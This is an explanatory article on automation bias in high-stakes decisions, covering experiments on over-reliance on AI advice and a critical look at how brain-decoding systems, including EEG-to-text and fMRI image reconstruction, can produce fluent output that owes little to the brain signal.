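# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI and neurotechnology outputs in high-stakes decisions

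## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. The machine may be a cockpit warning system, an AI program that suggests a diagnosis, or a device that turns recordings of brain activity into words. The bias matters most when mistakes have serious consequences and a person decides whether to act on the machine's output, as doctors, judges, police officers, pilots and benefit officials do.

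*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Swedish primary care. Doctors and medical students looked at photographs of eardrums and chose among three diagnoses: a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum, or an acute infection. One photograph showed a normal ear, with a translucent eardrum in its normal position and no sign of fluid. Minutes later, participants saw the same photograph beside a set of probabilities that appeared to come from an AI system, but that one of the researchers had made up. The highest probability was for a wrong diagnosis. These probabilities were the only new information available to participants who then switched from the right diagnosis to a wrong one. Participants made 174 such switches across this photograph and two others with wrong advice.

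### The terms

A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as those participants did. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour because a program that marks suspicious spots on X-rays did not mark it.

Definitions of commission errors differ, which affects how many are counted. *Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA, includes both people who followed a directive without checking it and people who followed it despite seeing contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reserves the term for clinicians who follow wrong advice although they already have contradictory information. Under this narrower definition, a doctor who follows wrong advice without opening the patient's chart has not made a commission error. Experiments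 usually use the wider definition, partly because it is easier to observe what participants did than what they noticed.

Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that the operator assumes is working. A pilot who stops checking the instruments is complacent even if nothing goes wrong, whereas automation bias can be observed only in a decision. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate phenomena. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, describes both positions and then uses the terms interchangeably.

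Three further terms describe how people respond to right and wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. These terms don't require a theory of what the person was thinking, whereas automation bias attributes over-reliance to the person skipping or discounting evidence.

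Algorithm aversion, in which people discount even good advice because it comes from an algorithm, is one explanation for under-reliance. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to present the same advice to participants as coming from a human and as coming from a program, because someone who rejects a program's correct answer might have rejected it from a colleague too. Published figures often lack this comparison. Hedman and colleagues report a score for "detrimental algorithmic aversion" based on the wrong answers participants kept despite correct advice, but with no human adviser for comparison, the score measures under-reliance without showing that aversion caused it.

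### From flight simulators to clinics

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults as well as flying the aircraft, largely because the industry and its regulators hoped to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, asked whether these computers also introduced new errors. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios designed to allow omission and commission errors. They attributed such errors to the use of automated cues as a mental short cut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

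The clearest early measurements come from Skitka's experiments with students. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target on a desktop computer. At the same time, they had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed action and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could avoid the aid's errors by checking the gauges and map and relying on what they showed.

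On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average, and 23% followed all six. But they had the better total score, 88.67 right responses out of 100 against 83.68, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid worked (83.03 against 71.85).

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can underestimate a machine's reliability and still make errors by relying on it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

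In a second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Working with a partner made no difference to omission or commission errors, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on every directive. Telling students that they must check each directive brought no reliable improvement. Explicitly teaching students about both kinds of error reduced only commission errors, to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training.

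These studies are old. Their participants were mostly novices at an unfamiliar game, and the aid was a script, not a learning system. The studies established that automation bias can occur even when contrary evidence is freely available on the same screen, but their error rates are a poor guide to how often a doctor or a judge errs today.

Two reviews shaped later research on the subject. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap and share a basis in how people allocate attention. In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt extended the subject to medicine by systematically reviewing research on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. They reported that most of the research showed better overall performance with such software, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it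 could introduce. Skitka's students had also performed better overall while making a new kind of mistake.

### How experimenters detect it

Skitka's first experiment compared two groups that faced the same events, one with an automated aid and one without. Of the six events where the aid failed, the aided group missed an average of 2.44 and the unaided group missed 0.18. This difference makes it hard to attribute the aided group's misses to ordinary inattention.

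Skitka reported no comparison between the groups for commission errors, reasoning that the unaided students had no directive to follow. Her totals still allow a rough one. The unaided students averaged 83.68 correct responses, including 71.85 on the ordinary events and 5.82 on those where the aid was silent. That leaves about six, so they must have responded correctly to nearly all of the six remaining events. The aided students, who were given wrong directives on those six events, responded correctly to about two.

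A good aid rarely errs, so an experimenter who waited for natural errors would need a very large number of cases. Researchers therefore script the advice and decide in advance where it will be wrong. In the eardrum study, it was wrong for three of 21 photographs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more elaborate version by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review, such a study measures how people respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice and does not test a tool in use.

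Scripted errors can also fall on unrepresentative cases. The three eardrum photographs with wrong advice were harder than the other 18. Without advice, participants got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. People may find it harder to reject bad advice on a case they already find difficult, and Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their estimate of automation bias.

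Their study also had no separate control group. Each participant answered, saw the advice and answered again, serving as their own comparison. Of these designs, only this one identifies which individual answers people abandon. However, second answers also differ from first answers for other reasons, such as fatigue, familiarity or a change of mind. The sequence also makes people commit to a view before they see the advice, whereas in many workplaces the output is on the screen from the start. Results from the two arrangements may differ.

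### Two measures of influence

For numerical judgements, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 40%, sees a program's estimate of 60%, and settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they moved halfway to it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, since the denominator is zero. The weight is above 1 if the person overshoots the advice and below 0 if they move away from it.

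The weight measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but not whether they should have. In the example, where the weight is 0.75, the doctor's error shrinks from 18 points to 3 if the true risk is 58%, but grows from 5 points to 20 if the true risk is 35%. A high average weight is therefore evidence of influence, but it is evidence of over-reliance only when the experimenter separates good advice from bad.

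For diagnoses, verdicts and other choices between categories, the most direct measure is the share of initially right answers that people abandon after wrong advice. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis built on twenty simulated prescribing cases, analysed such changes as "decision switches". In the eardrum study, participants initially gave 322 right answers on photographs for which they then received wrong advice. They abandoned 174 of those answers (54%).

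Some of those switches would have happened anyway. Participants also changed 284 of 3,132 right answers (about 9%) after advice that agreed with them, which is roughly how often people abandon a right answer when the aid doesn't advise it. The 9% is uncertain because the study's counts for those photographs imply a final accuracy of 78%, while its accuracy table gives 83%. The counts for the wrong-advice photographs match the reported accuracy, and the discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between 54% and 9%.

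How a study summarises such counts can change its conclusion. Hedman and colleagues give an automation-bias score of 1.2, which matches 174 abandoned answers divided by 148 kept ones, and they treat a score above 1 as a sign that the aid misled people. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, and the researchers report that wrong suggestions did not mislead them. But a ratio of 0.9 means that these doctors abandoned nearly half of their right answers, and their accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%. They were misled less often than the others, but the cut-off at 1 classes them as not misled at all.

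### A worked example of 100 cases

Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. Working alone, a person is right in 60 of those 80 cases and in 14 of the 20 where the aid is wrong. When shown the aid's advice, the person is right in 75 of the 80 and 8 of the 20.

| | Aid right (80 cases) | Aid wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Person right with advice | 75 | 8 | 83 |
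| Change | +15 | −6 | +9 |

Total accuracy rises from 74 to 83, which is better than either the person or the aid alone. But reporting only the totals would hide that the person lost 6 of 14 right answers, or 43%, where the aid was wrong. (This assumes that no wrong answer became right in those cases; if some did, the person abandoned more than six right answers.) Gains in the left-hand column outweigh this loss because the aid is right four times as often as it is wrong.

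With perfectly appropriate reliance, a person would have accepted the advice whenever it was right and kept their own answer whenever it was wrong, scoring 80 + 14 = 94. The actual score was 11 lower, with 5 points lost to under-reliance and 6 to over-reliance.

The advice repaired 15 answers and spoiled 6, a net gain of nine, but it does more harm than good if a spoiled answer does more than two and a half times the harm that a repaired one avoids. The gain also depends on the aid remaining as accurate as it was. The person gains 15 answers per 80 cases of right advice and loses 6 per 20 cases of wrong advice. If those rates held while the aid got worse, perhaps because a hospital used it on a different kind of patient, the benefit would vanish once the aid was right in fewer than about 62 cases in 100. People might notice the decline and adjust, but automation bias is a reason to doubt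 that they would do so quickly.

Real participants showed the same pattern in the eardrum study. Their accuracy over all 21 photographs rose from 64% to 75%, but their accuracy on the three with wrong advice fell from 41% to 25%.

### Why agreement does not prove bias

Organisations that use decision aids often know only how frequently their staff accept the output, and that rate is hard to interpret. If the 100 cases above are yes-or-no questions, the person's final answers match the aid's in 87 of them (both are right in 75 and wrong in 12). But the person's unaided answers would have matched the aid's in 66 cases, because two fairly accurate judges often reach the same answer. An auditor who finds 87% agreement cannot tell how much of it comes from the aid's influence without knowing what the staff would have decided alone, and cannot tell good influence from bad without knowing the right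 answers.

Even a switch from a right answer to a wrong one is only weak evidence of automation bias, because deferring to the aid can be the better strategy. The person in the example is right 74 times alone and would be right 80 times by always copying the aid. Someone who cannot tell which cases the aid gets wrong therefore does better to defer, although this loses all 14 of the answers they would have got right alone where the aid fails. The eardrum participants were in a similar position. They had only a photograph and their own judgement to weigh against the advice, and they would have scored 86% by copying every suggestion, well above the 75% they achieved. Their 174 switches measure the damage done by wrong advice, but it is less clear whether they also measure bias, in the sense of neglected evidence.

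Skitka addressed this difficulty by telling students that the gauges were always accurate, so following the aid against a gauge was an error regardless of the aid's record. She then used written scenarios that stated the reliability of both the aid and the ordinary instruments, each at 99%, 80% or 50%. A student who follows a bad directive in the simulator may never have looked at the gauge, but a person who prefers an 80% reliable aid to a 99% reliable gauge in a scenario has seen the better evidence and discounted it.

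### Where neurotechnology comes in

The experiments above all concern automated aids or advice presented as AI, and none tested decoded brain signals. Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter nervous system activity, and the recording devices matter most here. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. A decoder is a statistical model that maps such recordings to a label, a sentence, an image or a command. A brain-computer interface (BCI) uses brain activity to produce text or speech, or to control a device.

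The definitions apply to neurotechnology with little change. A clinician who acts on a wrongly decoded "yes" from a patient who cannot speak makes a commission error, and one who overlooks a patient's awareness because the decoder detected nothing makes an omission error. The measurements are harder to transfer. To plant errors, an experimenter must know the right answer, and the answer-advice-answer sequence requires a participant who can form a view before seeing the output. A relative reading a decoded sentence may have no gauge to check it against and no earlier view of their own. Checking the output independently then takes far more time and effort than glancing at a gauge on the screen, as Skitka's participants could.

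## What a decoded brain signal represents

Turning brain activity into a sentence on a screen takes six steps: recording, cleaning, feature extraction, decoding, language modeling and display. For pictures, an image generator replaces the language model. Each step loses some information about the brain's activity or adds information from elsewhere. Research on these steps mostly tests the decoders and does not measure how much people rely on them, but it shows how much of a sentence or picture can come from sources other than the brain.

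### From electrodes to a sentence

An electrode on the scalp picks up a blurred mixture of activity from many brain areas, along with signals from muscles and eye movements. Implanted electrodes give a clearer recording but usually cover less of the brain. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) compares microelectrode arrays, which record cells firing in a small patch of cortex, with electrocorticography (ECoG), in which electrodes on the brain's surface cover a wider area in less detail. An fMRI scanner can cover the whole brain, but it measures blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, and a single trial gives a weak signal. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures. The fMRI benchmarks it compares all average several trials, so their scores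 don't measure how well a decoder would read a single thought.

Researchers then filter out blinks, muscle activity and electrical interference, which can remove some brain activity too. They also discard damaged recordings, so the published accuracy applies only to usable recordings. For example, *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) excluded sentences with missing values.

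Feature extraction reduces the cleaned recording to a manageable set of numbers. Jo and colleagues used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They represented each word by 840 numbers, which give the average strength of the signal in eight frequency bands while the reader's eyes rested on that word. Averaging erases the order of events within that period. The word boundaries come from the eye tracker, not the EEG. Finding them this way requires a text to read, so it would not work for a paralysed person silently composing a sentence.

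The decoder converts these features into the output its designers trained it to produce. In implanted speech BCIs, this is often a series of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. A 2024 device by Card and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, estimates phoneme probabilities every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds likely English words and sentences that fit those probabilities.

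The display usually shows only the highest-ranked sentence and omits the other candidates. Some devices also speak the sentence in a synthetic version of the user's voice, or through an animated face, which adds fluency that was not in the brain recording.

### Why one pattern does not identify one mental state

Most decoding experiments establish that a mental state produces a pattern of brain activity. To infer the state from the pattern, one also has to know how often the pattern occurs without that state. Suppose a pattern appears on 90% of the occasions when a person tries to speak and on 30% of the occasions when they silently rehearse words. If silent rehearsal is five times as common, only 0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.3), or 37.5%, of the pattern's appearances come from an attempt to speak. (An EEG test that treats a suspect's brain response as a sign of recognition depends on the same backward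 inference.)

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) found that activity in the motor cortex of four participants during inner speech was highly correlated with activity during attempted speech. The researchers could decode imagined sentences in real time, as well as some of what participants silently said to themselves while counting or recalling a sequence. They also found a component of the activity that separates an intention to speak from inner speech, and demonstrated ways to stop a device from accidentally decoding private speech. Without such a safeguard, a decoder may output words that its user didn't intend to say.

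A decoder can also find content that the person doesn't consciously experience. Zhang, Liang and Zhou describe a study of people with aphantasia, who cannot voluntarily form mental images. Researchers could decode from their primary visual cortex what these people were trying to imagine, but unlike other participants' patterns, theirs did not match those produced by seeing. Detecting a red apple in someone's brain activity therefore doesn't establish that the person pictured one.

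The same thought produces different recordings on different days. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), two participants silently recalled sentences they had just read, repeating the same sentences over several days. On one measure of similarity, recordings of the same sentence on different days scored 18.3%, while recordings of different sentences made close together in time scored 21.5%, so timing mattered more than the sentence. A second measure did not reproduce that order, but it also showed almost no difference between same and different sentences across days.

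### Accuracy with a short list of answers

Many of the highest reported accuracies come from tests with a short list of possible answers. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025) reports 70.9% accuracy for a decoder choosing among 13 classes of speech, where guessing would score about 8%. The participants spoke aloud, which also produces muscle signals at the scalp. If someone says a word outside the list, such a decoder still returns one of its 13 answers, unless its designers include an option to return no answer.

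One implanted device shows how much the list matters. He and colleagues report that Wairagkar and colleagues turned brain activity directly into synthetic speech and played it to listeners. When listeners could choose among six sentences, they picked the right one 94% of the time. When they had to write down what they heard without any options, their median word error rate was 44%. This rate counts every wrong, missing and extra word and divides the total by the number of words in the correct sentence:

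word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct sentence

It can exceed 100% if the output contains many extra words.

A long list of test items doesn't solve the problem if the items fall into a few obvious groups. A common test for reconstructed pictures asks whether the output is closer to the right picture than to one other picture. Zhang, Liang and Zhou calculate how a decoder would score if it recognised only the category, such as "airplane" or "giraffe", and guessed within it. With k equally common categories, its accuracy is:

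accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

With ten categories this gives 95%, although the decoder has no information about which airplane or giraffe the person saw.

The order in which pictures are shown can also make a decoder accurate for reasons unrelated to their content. EEG signals drift over time, so if researchers show all the pictures of one category together, a decoder can learn to recognise when a signal was recorded instead of what the person saw. Zhang, Liang and Zhou cite a reanalysis of an early EEG experiment with 40 categories, in which accuracy fell to chance once the pictures appeared in rapid, mixed order.

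### The prior

In an open situation, a decoder must choose among far more sentences than a noisy signal can separate. Systems narrow the choice with a prior, which is what the system expects before it sees the brain signal, usually learned from large collections of text. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The left side is the probability of a sentence given the recorded signal. On the right, the first term measures how well the signal fits the sentence, and the second is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all candidate sentences gives the probabilities. The same rule applies to pictures, with a prior that favours natural-looking images.

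Suppose a patient who cannot speak is trying to say "I want to stop", and the system has only two candidates, that sentence and "I want to sleep". The brain signal favours "stop" by 3 to 1, but "I want to sleep" is nine times as common in the language model's training text.

| | Fit to the signal | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to stop" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| "I want to sleep" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.75 |

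The system gives "sleep" a probability of 0.75 and prints that sentence. Someone reading the screen cannot see that the brain signal pointed to the other sentence. Displaying the 75% confidence wouldn't reveal this, because the figure combines both sources. If the signal were replaced by random noise that fitted both sentences equally well, the probability of "sleep" would rise to 0.9, so the displayed confidence would be higher with no information from the brain.

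The probability of 0.75 is correct if this patient, in this situation, says "I want to sleep" nine times as often. But the prior comes from a general collection of text, which doesn't describe one patient during one medical procedure, and rare sentences are sometimes the most important.

A reader can also count the prior twice. A nurse might already think, because it is late, that "sleep" is nine times as likely as "stop". Combining this belief with the brain signal alone would give odds of 3 to 1 for "sleep". But if the nurse treats the printed sentence, which largely repeats this expectation, as new evidence with odds of 3 to 1, the combined odds become 27 to 1, a probability of 96%.

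Engineers also choose how much weight to give the prior, commonly by raising it to a power before multiplying. A power of 0.5 turns the prior's 9 to 1 odds into 3 to 1, which exactly cancels the signal. With any smaller power, the system prints "stop", even though the patient's brain activity hasn't changed.

Priors are widely used because they usually improve accuracy. In a 2023 device by Willett and colleagues, the decoder got 19.7% of phonemes wrong before the language model was applied. If errors were independent, the decoder would get all the phonemes right in only about 42% of four-phoneme words. With the language model, the device got roughly three in four words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

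Adding a language model doesn't always improve decoding, however. *When More Is Not Better* (2026) tested a P300 speller, which detects the brain's response when the letter a user wants lights up on a screen. Adding a language model made performance worse on average, and so did adding a larger one. Fitting the decoder to the individual user beforehand removed most of the harm. Without that fitting, the language model received a poor reading of the signal.

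### Replacing the brain signal with noise

In a noise test, researchers replace the brain signal with random numbers and check whether the system's output or score changes. If the system scores as well on noise as on brain recordings, its score is not evidence that it decodes brain activity.

Jo and colleagues ran this test on systems meant to turn EEG into unrestricted text. The systems joined an EEG encoder to a pretrained language model. They trained each system on either EEG or noise and then tested it on either EEG or noise, covering all four combinations. They used different sentences for training and testing.

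They also examined teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous word each time it predicts the next one. If the right sentence is "The film was dull" and the model guesses "book" as the second word, it still receives "film" before guessing the third. Teacher forcing is useful in training, but no one could supply the correct words for a real user, whose sentence is unknown. Using it in a test gives the language model most of the answer and hides how quickly errors would otherwise accumulate.

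The results below are for BART, one of three language models that Jo and colleagues tested. BLEU-1 is a score out of 100 based on how many words in the output also appear in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 without teacher forcing | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

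Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, while EEG made no useful difference. T5, one of the other models, scored about one point higher with EEG after training on EEG, but its word error rate was still 111%. Without teacher forcing, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. For a lukewarm film review, the system trained and tested on EEG produced the fluent, specific but unrelated sentence "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

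The problem persisted in newer systems. In 2026, Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested eight models on ZuCo and found no statistically distinguishable difference between their performance on EEG and on noise. They attributed this partly to the data, because ZuCo has no recordings of the same person reading the same sentence in several sessions. Their own benchmark, COFETT, provides such recordings from two participants, whom they selected from seven volunteers for their performance on an attention test.

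COFETT does separate EEG from noise, but on an easier task than writing out a sentence. The models had to predict a sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning. The best model's output correlated with the correct embedding at 0.17 when given EEG and 0.07 when given noise. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentences with new ones, the correlation for EEG input fell to 0.07. Scores for written text still barely differed, with a BLEU-1 of 16.2 for EEG and 16.0 for noise.

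This is evidence that EEG contains some information about silently recalled sentences, but it only weakly supports the researchers' more optimistic conclusion that the method holds promise for practical use. They roughly project that reaching the level of machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence. Adding training sentences from outside the test set also brought no further improvement, which is a bad sign for a device meant to decode sentences its user has never rehearsed.

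In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a system, SemKey, to depend on the brain signal. SemKey first estimates a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG, then makes the language model draw on the EEG as it generates each word. They compared SemKey with GLIM, a recent competing system, and with an older model, and measured how many of the correct sentence's nouns, verbs and other content words each system recovered.

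| System | Content words recovered from EEG | Content words recovered from noise | Output from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2.04% | 2.04% | The same sentence for every input |
| GLIM | 1.24% | 0.56% | Fluent sentences |
| SemKey | 2.71% | 0.04% | Gibberish |

SemKey passes the noise test. It produces gibberish when given noise instead of EEG, which is useful because a reader can see that something has gone wrong. But with real EEG it misses more than 97% of the content words, so a system's output can depend on the brain signal and still be wrong about nearly everything the person read.

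SemKey performs better when it only has to identify the right sentence among several. It succeeds 72% of the time with two candidates and 16% with 24. The test sentences come from two groups, film reviews and biographical or factual articles. If the groups were equally common, a system that recognised only the group would score 75% with two candidates, so recognising the group could explain SemKey's 72%. With 24 candidates, the same system would score about 8%, so SemKey must be using some further information, which could include sentence length or sentiment.

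Wang and colleagues also show why a BLEU score can mislead. Under the standard scoring method, the older model scored highest even though it printed the same sentence every time, because common words such as "the" and "was" match words in many correct sentences by chance.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, found a similar problem with pictures. They examined two systems that convert fMRI recordings into features describing an image's appearance and meaning, then pass those features to an image generator. Both had produced realistic reconstructions of photographs people saw in the scanner.

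The researchers shuffled the test recordings so that they no longer contained information about which photograph the person had seen. They then generated five images and kept the one most similar to the real photograph, as one of the original studies had done. This still produced convincing matches.

The procedure works partly because someone who knows the answer selects the image, and partly because the photographs weren't very varied. The dataset had about 30,000 brain samples per person, but the photographs fell into only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The same clusters appeared in training and testing. A generator that picked at random among 40 equally common clusters would get at least one of five images from the right cluster about 12% of the time, which is often enough to fill a page with impressive examples.

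The decoder itself also limits the variety of its output. In the linear systems that Shirakawa and colleagues analysed, the predicted features of a new image are a weighted sum of features from the training images:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training images, and the brain recording determines the weights m₁ to m_N. If the training images are clustered, the predictions tend to stay close to those clusters, which the researchers call "output dimension collapse". They removed one cluster at a time from training, such as all the skiing pictures, and tested whether the decoder could still identify that cluster. Its accuracy was frequently 0%. But on an easier test, choosing between the right image and one alternative, its accuracy often stayed above chance, so reporting only that test would have hidden the failure.

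The researchers also tested the systems on a dataset whose designers had kept the training and test categories apart. The images were again realistic but much less accurate, even for simple geometric shapes. An older method without a text-guided generator gave more faithful results on both datasets, so the brain recordings did contain visual information, but the newer systems obscured it with plausible detail. Even when the researchers supplied the correct features, as if the decoding had been perfect, the newer systems generated images with a similar meaning but a different appearance.

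Imagined pictures are even harder to decode, because the brain signal is weaker and nobody else can see what the person imagined. Researchers usually score the output against a picture that the participant memorised earlier. Zhang, Liang and Zhou compiled published tests in which people chose which of two reconstructions better matched the target, so guessing would score 50%. For the five systems that did better than chance, accuracy was between 6 and 26 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. MindEye2 had the highest score for complex scenes that people saw, at 91%, but scored 65% when they imagined them.

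The most successful system for imagined pictures, MIRAGE, scored 78%. The incorrect option came from running random brain patterns through the same system, so raters could not succeed just by choosing the more realistic picture. The score is good evidence that some information came from the brain, but it doesn't establish that the visual details were right.

Scoring methods can also favour the system under test. A 2024 study by Koide-Majima and colleagues reported 75.6% accuracy in identifying imagined natural images, compared with 50.4% for an older method. Zhang, Liang and Zhou note that each method was scored by its own measure of similarity, and they cite a later reanalysis that criticised this as circular. The reanalysis also objected that the study had selected its best examples, and found that the study's new sampling step produced the same results as standard optimisation.

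### Implanted devices that track attempted speech

Implanted speech BCIs do not share the failures of EEG-to-text systems. They record from areas that control the mouth and throat while a person tries to speak, and their decoders recover much of the speech before a language model adds anything. Willett's decoder, for example, identified about four in five phonemes correctly at that stage. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a character error rate of 23.8% without an external language model, for one participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. Many of the errors were misplaced boundaries between words. A decoder trained on sentences can learn some regularities of language by itself, but such results would be very hard to explain if the brain signal contributed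 little.

The table gives word error rates for four devices. The figures come from He and colleagues and from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), another review. Moses's and Metzger's groups used ECoG, while Willett's and Card's used microelectrode arrays. Each row covers one participant.

| Device | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues, 2021 | 50 words | 25.6% |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 50 words | 9.1% |
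| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1,024 words | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024, copying sentences | 125,000 words | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024, conversation | 125,000 words | 3.7% |

Card's result is far better than the others, but it comes from one man with ALS and may not carry over to people with different injuries or electrode positions. The tasks and sentences also differed between studies, so the table is not a fair ranking. The conversation figure covers only speech for which the researchers had a record of the intended words.

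A 2.5% word error rate means one word in 40 is wrong. Card's participant produced about 32 words a minute when copying sentences, so there was about one error every 75 seconds. The rate weights every word equally, so replacing "not" with "now" in "I do not want it" counts the same as replacing "the" with "a". Many of the remaining errors will also read naturally because the language model selects likely sentences.

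### Confidence and error detection

A reader could manage such errors if the device indicated which words to doubt. Its confidence scores would need to be calibrated, meaning that words given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The scores would also need to be generally higher for right words than for wrong ones. A device that is right 90% of the time and gives every word 90% confidence is calibrated, but those scores don't help the reader find the mistakes.

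*Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that current brain-to-text systems are poorly calibrated and that their confidence does not reliably distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. The researchers altered the decoder's probabilities while leaving its first choice unchanged, and found that better calibration could substantially improve performance after a language model combined those probabilities with its own. They used the correct answers to make these changes, and no working device has those answers, so the result shows how much better confidence estimates could help but not how to produce them.

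A decoder's confidence can be informative in a narrower task. When classifying spoken EEG into 13 classes, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 87.0% when the decoder answered only in the half of cases where it was most confident. In the other half, it must have been right only about 55% of the time. A device that used this rule would give no answer on half of attempts, and 13% of the answers it did give would still be wrong.

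A device could also look for signs that the user has noticed an error. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2025) found that activity in this area changed when users of a speech BCI saw a wrong word on the screen. The device could identify its own errors from this activity with up to 86% accuracy. The activity also differed between types of error, such as words that sounded different from the intended word and words that meant something different. Unlike a confidence score, this signal reflects the user's response to the output, so it could reveal an error even when the language model assigns the wrong text a high probability. But it depends on the user noticing the error, and another decoder has to interpret it.

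An accuracy of 86% would also produce many false alarms on a device that makes few errors. If the detector is right 86% of the time for both wrong and right words, then in 1,000 words with an error rate of 2.5%, it would catch about 21 of the 25 errors but also flag about 137 correct words. Only about one flag in seven would mark a real mistake, compared with two in three at an error rate of 25%. The detector would still be useful on the more accurate device, since only about four errors would remain among more than 800 unflagged words, but the user would have to confirm many words that were already right.

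## Why people accept outputs they cannot check

A person who uses a speech BCI knows what they meant to say and can notice a wrong word on the screen, but a nurse or relative reading it usually can't. Many people who receive AI advice could check it but don't. Researchers have proposed several causes: limited attention, mental shortcuts, trust, the time and effort of checking, shifted responsibility and fluent presentation. Nearly all of the evidence comes from studies of automated aids and AI advice. The exception is research on the persuasive appeal of neuroscience, which mostly tested explanations and pictures, not decoded brain signals.

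### Limited attention

People who monitor a machine while doing other work have less attention left for checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded from earlier experiments that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Skitka's students had a competing task of this kind, because they were tracking a moving target while the aid monitored the gauges.

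Some evidence suggests that divided attention is not the main cause of automation bias. If it were, interruptions and harder tasks should produce more errors. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this by having 120 final-year medical students use a simulated prescribing system that sometimes gave wrong alerts or missed a problem. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected the number of automation-bias errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

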